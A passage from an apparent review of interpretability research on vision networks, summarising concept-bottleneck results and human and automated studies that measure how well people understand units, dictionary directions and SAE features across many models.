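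Rudin's general argument is that if the "Rashomon set", the set of all models about as accurate as the best one, is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. Limited data often allows many models of similar accuracy. This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular task or that training can find it. All the accurate models of an image collection might rely on patterns that people cannot name.

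The x-ray results fit Rudin's view, since radiologists define the severity of arthritis by the same concepts the model uses. Elsewhere, the designs that lose little accuracy tend to impose weak constraints. Joint bottlenecks are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks but leak information, ProtoPNet's matches can depend on things people do not see, and Sparse CLIP describes an image with hundreds of active features. Stricter designs lose more accuracy. Independent bottlenecks had an error rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's when identifying birds, and the SAE-based bottleneck lost 3 to 7 points of accuracy with five concepts per prediction, even though leakage helped it somewhat.

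It may be possible to reduce these losses. The method of De Santis and colleagues lost far less accuracy than LF-CBM with the same number of concepts, which suggests that part of the loss comes from poorly chosen concepts. On the x-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues found that a model given the true values of all ten concepts had an error of only 0.16, compared with 0.42 for joint training. Most of the error there comes from recognising the concepts in the image, a task still done by an ordinary, opaque network.

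## How well people understand the features of different networks

Even networks not designed to be interpretable may differ in how easily people can understand their features. The surest test is to show people what activates a feature and see whether they can predict where or when it will be active. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers have put almost all their effort into new methods of explanation and very little into measuring how interpretable the models are.

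### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that several later studies adopted. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one they think strongly activates the unit, and random guessing is right half the time.

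The experiment used InceptionV1 and compared real photographs with synthetic images produced by the 2017 visualisation method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference, and neither did using units that the method's inventors had picked out as easy to interpret.

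Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, because people mainly want to know how a network responds to natural images. Synthetic images have improved since then. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated generated images for 100 SAE features, and a newer method scored higher than MACO. But the raters compared generated images only with each other, so the study does not show that the new ones are as helpful as photographs.

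### From nine networks to 835

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks on the same task, using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two versions of CLIP. People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Adversarial training made synthetic images more useful, but photographs still helped far more.

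A score of 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it dropped almost to chance. People could recognise the most extreme cases but couldn't predict how a unit behaves on more ordinary images.

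Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. For a test image $q$, they take its average similarity to the strongly activating examples $E^+$ and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

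$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the correct choice and $q^-$ the wrong one, the estimated probability of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}} ,$$

where $k$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. Suppose that the correct image has average similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, and the wrong one has 0.35 and 0.40. The values of $\Delta$ are then 0.30 and −0.05, and with $k = 6$ the probability is about 0.89. A unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

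Across the units that people had already judged, the automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 possible given the noise in the human scores. The method also worked on new units. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 236 people on the units with the highest and lowest automatic scores in two networks, and people did much better on the high-scoring units.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and much of the difference came from how many nearly uninterpretable units each network had. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation about −0.5). Similarly, when a single ResNet-50 was trained, its average score jumped in the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy rose, possibly because complex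 features gradually replaced simple detectors of colour and shape.

More accurate networks can also be more interpretable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable, as were vision transformers. It used different automatic measures and checked them in user studies.

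### Units compared with dictionary directions

These comparisons may be unfair to networks that store their features along directions instead of in single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, with 481 participants and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those images. One group of participants then saw examples for the units, and another saw examples for the matching directions.

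A participant can sometimes solve the task without knowing what the feature is. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, for example, the answer is probably the photograph without a monkey. To make such guessing harder, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images from the same or related ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. The table gives the results with this control.

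| Network | Units | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions were easier to understand than units in both networks, and people did better on directions from deeper layers. The directions affected the networks' class scores at least as much as the units did, so the improvement did not come from choosing clear but unimportant patterns. ResNet-50 was clearly easier to understand than the other network when people were tested on directions, but the difference was not significant for units. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units, which would explain why testing its units one at a time underestimates how understandable it is.

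The experiment shows that a clear pattern can often be extracted from the images that activate a unit. But each unit had its own small dictionary and contributed only its most common direction, so the directions in a dictionary for a whole layer might not all be as clear. The evidence for SAEs is even weaker. Zimmermann and colleagues applied their automatic score to two kinds of SAE in an exploratory test and found no systematic improvement over the original layer.

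### Right answers without useful examples

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much the shortcut matters. They kept the original task but replaced the nine strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50% if the task measured only understanding. Instead, people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

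| Network | Normal task | Uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

ResNet-50 looked more interpretable in the 2023 study, but subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead. That lead nearly disappears if each gain is instead divided by the largest gain possible, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Both networks achieve about 57% of their possible gain, which makes them practically equal. With either correction, a three-point difference on the original task is poor evidence that one network is easier to understand.

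The same problem may affect the comparison of 835 networks. The automatic score rises when a test image is unlike the weakly activating examples, so a high score can also come from elimination. Its close agreement with human scores does not rule this out, because people could also choose by elimination.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues asked people to click on a feature's location and to describe the feature. These two tasks replaced a choice between two images, which people can get right by eliminating the wrong one. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on the final layer of each of six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labels, and the other four were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. To test comparable features in each network, the researchers chose 559 ImageNet images from different categories and took the three features that contributed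 most to a linear classifier's prediction for each image. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network.

Participants first studied a MACO image of the feature and nine photographs with heatmaps. The score for a click on a new photograph depends on the percentile $p$ of the clicked pixel in that photograph's heatmap. If $p_\mu$ is the percentile of the heatmap's average value, the score is

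$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average activation therefore scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the image. For a feature confined to a small area, the average might lie at the 80th percentile, in which case a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. For a more diffuse feature with its average at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.88.

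Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would average 0.5 only if $p_\mu$ were 0.5. With $p_\mu = 0.8$, random clicks would average 0.35, so a score of 0.5 can reflect some understanding of a concentrated feature. The scale is still useful for comparing networks.

Participants who wrote descriptions also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A description's plausibility is its average CLIP similarity to small crops around the most active spot in each of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong features had an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model.

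### Results for six vision transformers

The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The next table gives the median pointing and description scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. The last column shows the ImageNet accuracy of linear classifiers for the same networks, from Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

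| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% |

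People understood the features of ViT-B significantly better than those of the four foundation models, all of similar size. This held whether or not a foundation model had learned from captions.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, but they show that a researcher's feeling of having understood a feature is a poor guide to whether they have. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports features that are active everywhere except on an animal. A person might confidently describe such a feature as grass, which is one way this mismatch could happen.

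The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. The main analysis used RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image to see which ones matter to the feature. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) shrank, and ViT-S fell to 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP came last under both methods, so the evidence that their features are harder to understand is stronger.

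The choice of SAE seems to matter less. Between 50% and 84% of each network's features had a reasonably close match in a second SAE trained from a different seed. Restricting the analysis to these features changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points and left both label-trained networks ahead.

The design may still favour networks trained on labels. The SAEs learned from ImageNet photographs, and the researchers selected features by their importance for ImageNet classes. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to recognise such classes, which people can name, so their most important features may be unusually easy to recognise on this test. Features that DINOv2 uses for estimating depth, for example, were unlikely to be selected. The study also tested only the final layer, so it does not show whether earlier layers differ in the same way.

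### What the easier networks have in common

Interpretability and performance were not significantly correlated for classifying images, outlining objects or grouping patches by object. Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are largely independent. But the correlation between pointing and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 over six cases, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with anything from a strong trade-off to a moderate benefit. All six correlations with classification and outlining were negative, as was the one across 835 networks.

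How concentrated a network's features are was a much better predictor. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, the measure of concentration is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $H$ is 1 if only one is active, about 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are. Its correlation was 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature confined to one spot gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the active regions share.

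Part of this relationship could come from the measurements, since the same kind of heatmap determines both concentration and the pointing score. However, the scoring rule gives a concentrated feature a lower score for a click at the same percentile, so it is not an obvious cause. The heatmaps also determine the crops used to measure plausibility, but the networks' scores were similar when the researchers used whole images. Agreement is scored without the heatmaps, and its correlation was the weakest of the three and barely significant ($p = 0.048$).

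Networks whose similarity judgments matched people's at the level of broad categories also had more interpretable features. In the similarity test, people and networks pick the odd one out of three images. Agreement with people on broad distinctions had a correlation of 0.84 with the pointing score, while agreement on fine visual details had no significant correlation with it. On a second set of broad comparisons, however, the correlation was 0.71 and not significant. The study reports more than 30 correlations over the same six networks, so one or two could fall below $p = 0.05$ by chance.

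In an earlier study of hundreds of units, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activations are and how well people understood it. The two results can both be true, because the earlier study compares individual units and the later one compares whole networks through their SAE features. But the networks in the later study differ in many ways besides concentration, including their training data and objectives.

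DINOv3 is the most encouraging case for Colin and colleagues. Its training protects the quality of individual patch vectors, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing, though the two have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Researchers could test whether concentration is the reason by training otherwise identical networks with and without an objective that favours concentrated features.
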